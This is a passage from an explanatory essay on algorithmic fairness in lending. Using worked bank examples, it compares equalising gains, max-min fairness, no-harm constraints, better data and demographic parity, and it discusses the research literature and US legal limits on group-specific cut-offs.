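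Equalising gains, by contrast, can still level down. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2025) proposes equalising the average benefit to each group, using any measure of benefit that suits the case. In its invented example, two groups are alike except that one asks for loans $50,000 larger, so equal approval rates would send that group more money. Equalising the money lent lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the methods based on approval rates and error rates widened the funding gap. If money matters most, the amount lent is a better target than the number of approvals. But at the second bank, equalising gains would cut group A's gain from 42 to 21 without helping group B.

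Max-min fairness can greatly reduce the total benefit. Suppose a bank has 60 loans to divide between 60 applicants in group A, who would each gain 0.7, and 60 in group B, who would each gain 0.1. Max-min fairness gives group B 52.5 loans on average and group A 7.5, so that each group gains 5.25. The total gain is 10.5, whereas giving every loan to group A would produce 42. This amounts to counting group B's gains seven times as much as group A's. A regulator who would reject that weighting if somebody proposed it openly has no reason to accept it here. Unlike the priority view, max-min fairness over groups also gives no extra weight to badly off people in the better-off group.

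### Forbidding harm to any group

A regulator worried about levelling down could simply prohibit it. The bank would then maximise its total subject to

gain of each group ≥ that group's gain under the old rule.

These conditions are linear, so they are easy to combine with others. At the second bank, however, they rule out demographic parity. Only the original rule meets them, because it alone gives each group its largest possible gain, and that rule approves 60 people in one group and 30 in the other.

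If a default costs a borrower $200, the first bank can meet both conditions by lending to the 30 people in group B who have an even chance of repaying. This equalises approval rates at the bank's expense and leaves neither group worse off. It is therefore useful to check whether any rule meets both conditions before a regulator imposes parity.

In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), Zafar and colleagues ask that each group do at least as well as it would under parity. In *Fairness without Harm* (2019), Ustun, Liu and Parkes compare each group's results with those it would get from a single model that ignores group membership. Both teams also consider whether any group would prefer another group's rule to its own. Demographic parity at the second bank fails this test if people care about their gains, because group B gains 6 under its own rule but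 would gain 21 under group A's. It also fails if people care only about the number of loans, because group A gets 60 loans under its own rule but would get about 77 under group B's, which also accepts three in seven weak applicants.

A no-harm condition protects whoever did well under the old rule, so it preserves the results of any past discrimination that shaped that rule. For example, if a bank had always given all 60 of its loans to strong applicants in group A, the condition would forbid it from giving any to group B, even though an equal division would produce the same total.

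### Getting better information

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, divide the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in base rates + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error.

Better data can reduce both measurement error, where the records don't show what the decision maker wants to know, and estimation error, where the model has not learned the pattern in the records. But the gap in base rates comes from people's circumstances and needs a remedy outside the model.

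Measurement error can bias diabetes screening. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed the disease, then compared its estimates with records that also included blood tests. The model underestimated risk for everyone, especially for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, who may have had less chance to be diagnosed. Giving everyone blood tests could fix the problem, but adding race could not, because the model already used it.

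More information can help even when predictions are right on average, as they are at the second bank. For example, new data might show which of the weak applicants would repay.

| | Loans in A | Loans in B | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 30 | 42 | 21 |
| After | 80 | 65 | 62 | 56 |

Both groups gain, and the gap in approval rates halves from 30 points to 15. The average prediction for each group has not changed, but approvals depend on how predictions are spread around the cut-off, which the formula for averages does not include. If the bank also knew which strong applicants would default, it would lend to 74 people in group A and 62 in group B. The remaining gap of 12 points is the gap in base rates, so more data about repayment would not close it.

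New data can also widen or create a gap. If the data covered only group A, the bank would make 80 loans there and still 30 in group B. And if each default cost the bank 0.8 instead of 2, it would start by lending to all 200 applicants. Once it could identify the defaulters among the weak applicants, it would refuse 20 people in group A and 35 in group B, a gap of 15 points.

### The practical case for parity

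Weights, max-min fairness and no-harm conditions all require someone to estimate what people gain, and a company may have an incentive to estimate it badly. Rambachan and colleagues model a regulator who can't tell which firms are prejudiced or which features predict success. If the regulator bans the use of group membership, prejudiced firms turn to other features that reveal it. Allowing more features helps unprejudiced firms predict success but also gives prejudiced firms more ways to exclude people.

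In their model, full disclosure of the data, training method and decision rule solves this problem. The regulator can then make prejudiced firms decide as honest ones would, and discrimination disappears. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on which outcome to predict and that the regulator wants only to end discrimination. It also covers only bans on inputs, so it doesn't compare disclosure with a parity rule.

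Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness: A Tale of Two Approaches*, argues that weights have the advantage that organisations must state and justify them, but this holds only if organisations state them honestly. An outsider can count a bank's approvals but, without disclosure, can't tell whether the bank applied the weights it announced.

Parity can also partly protect against biased predictions. Suppose group B really has 60 strong applicants, like group A, but the second bank mistakes 30 of them for weak ones. However much weight the bank gives to group B's gains, it won't lend to those 30, because it believes the loans would do harm. Demographic parity makes the bank lend to 30 of the 70 people it considers weak. It expects 15 of them to repay, but about 20 do, which is evidence that its estimates are wrong.

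The extra loans are poor insurance for borrowers, because they raise group B's gain by only about 0.4 if the bank is mistaken in this way and lower it by 15 if its estimates are right. To justify requiring them, a regulator would need to suspect a worse bias or expect the bank to learn from the repayments. Biased past decisions also don't always produce predictions biased in the same direction. Rambachan and colleagues describe judges who release Black defendants only if they are safer than the white defendants they release. A model trained on the people released would predict lower risk for Black defendants and so favour them.

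The law limits both equity weights and parity constraints, because they usually lead to separate cut-offs for each group. Besides the American restrictions on lenders and colleges described earlier, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on job tests because of race or sex. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn in the preprint of *Learning to Be Fair* that optimising for parity between protected groups is itself illegal in some American settings.

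Removing group membership from the inputs may not prevent separate cut-offs in practice. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a trained model that had no access to group membership but still applied a different cut-off to each group, because other features revealed it. A planner can instead attach weights to something other than race or sex, such as low income. The theorem from *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* still applies, and the cut-offs then vary with income. How much this helps group B depends on how many of its members have low incomes.
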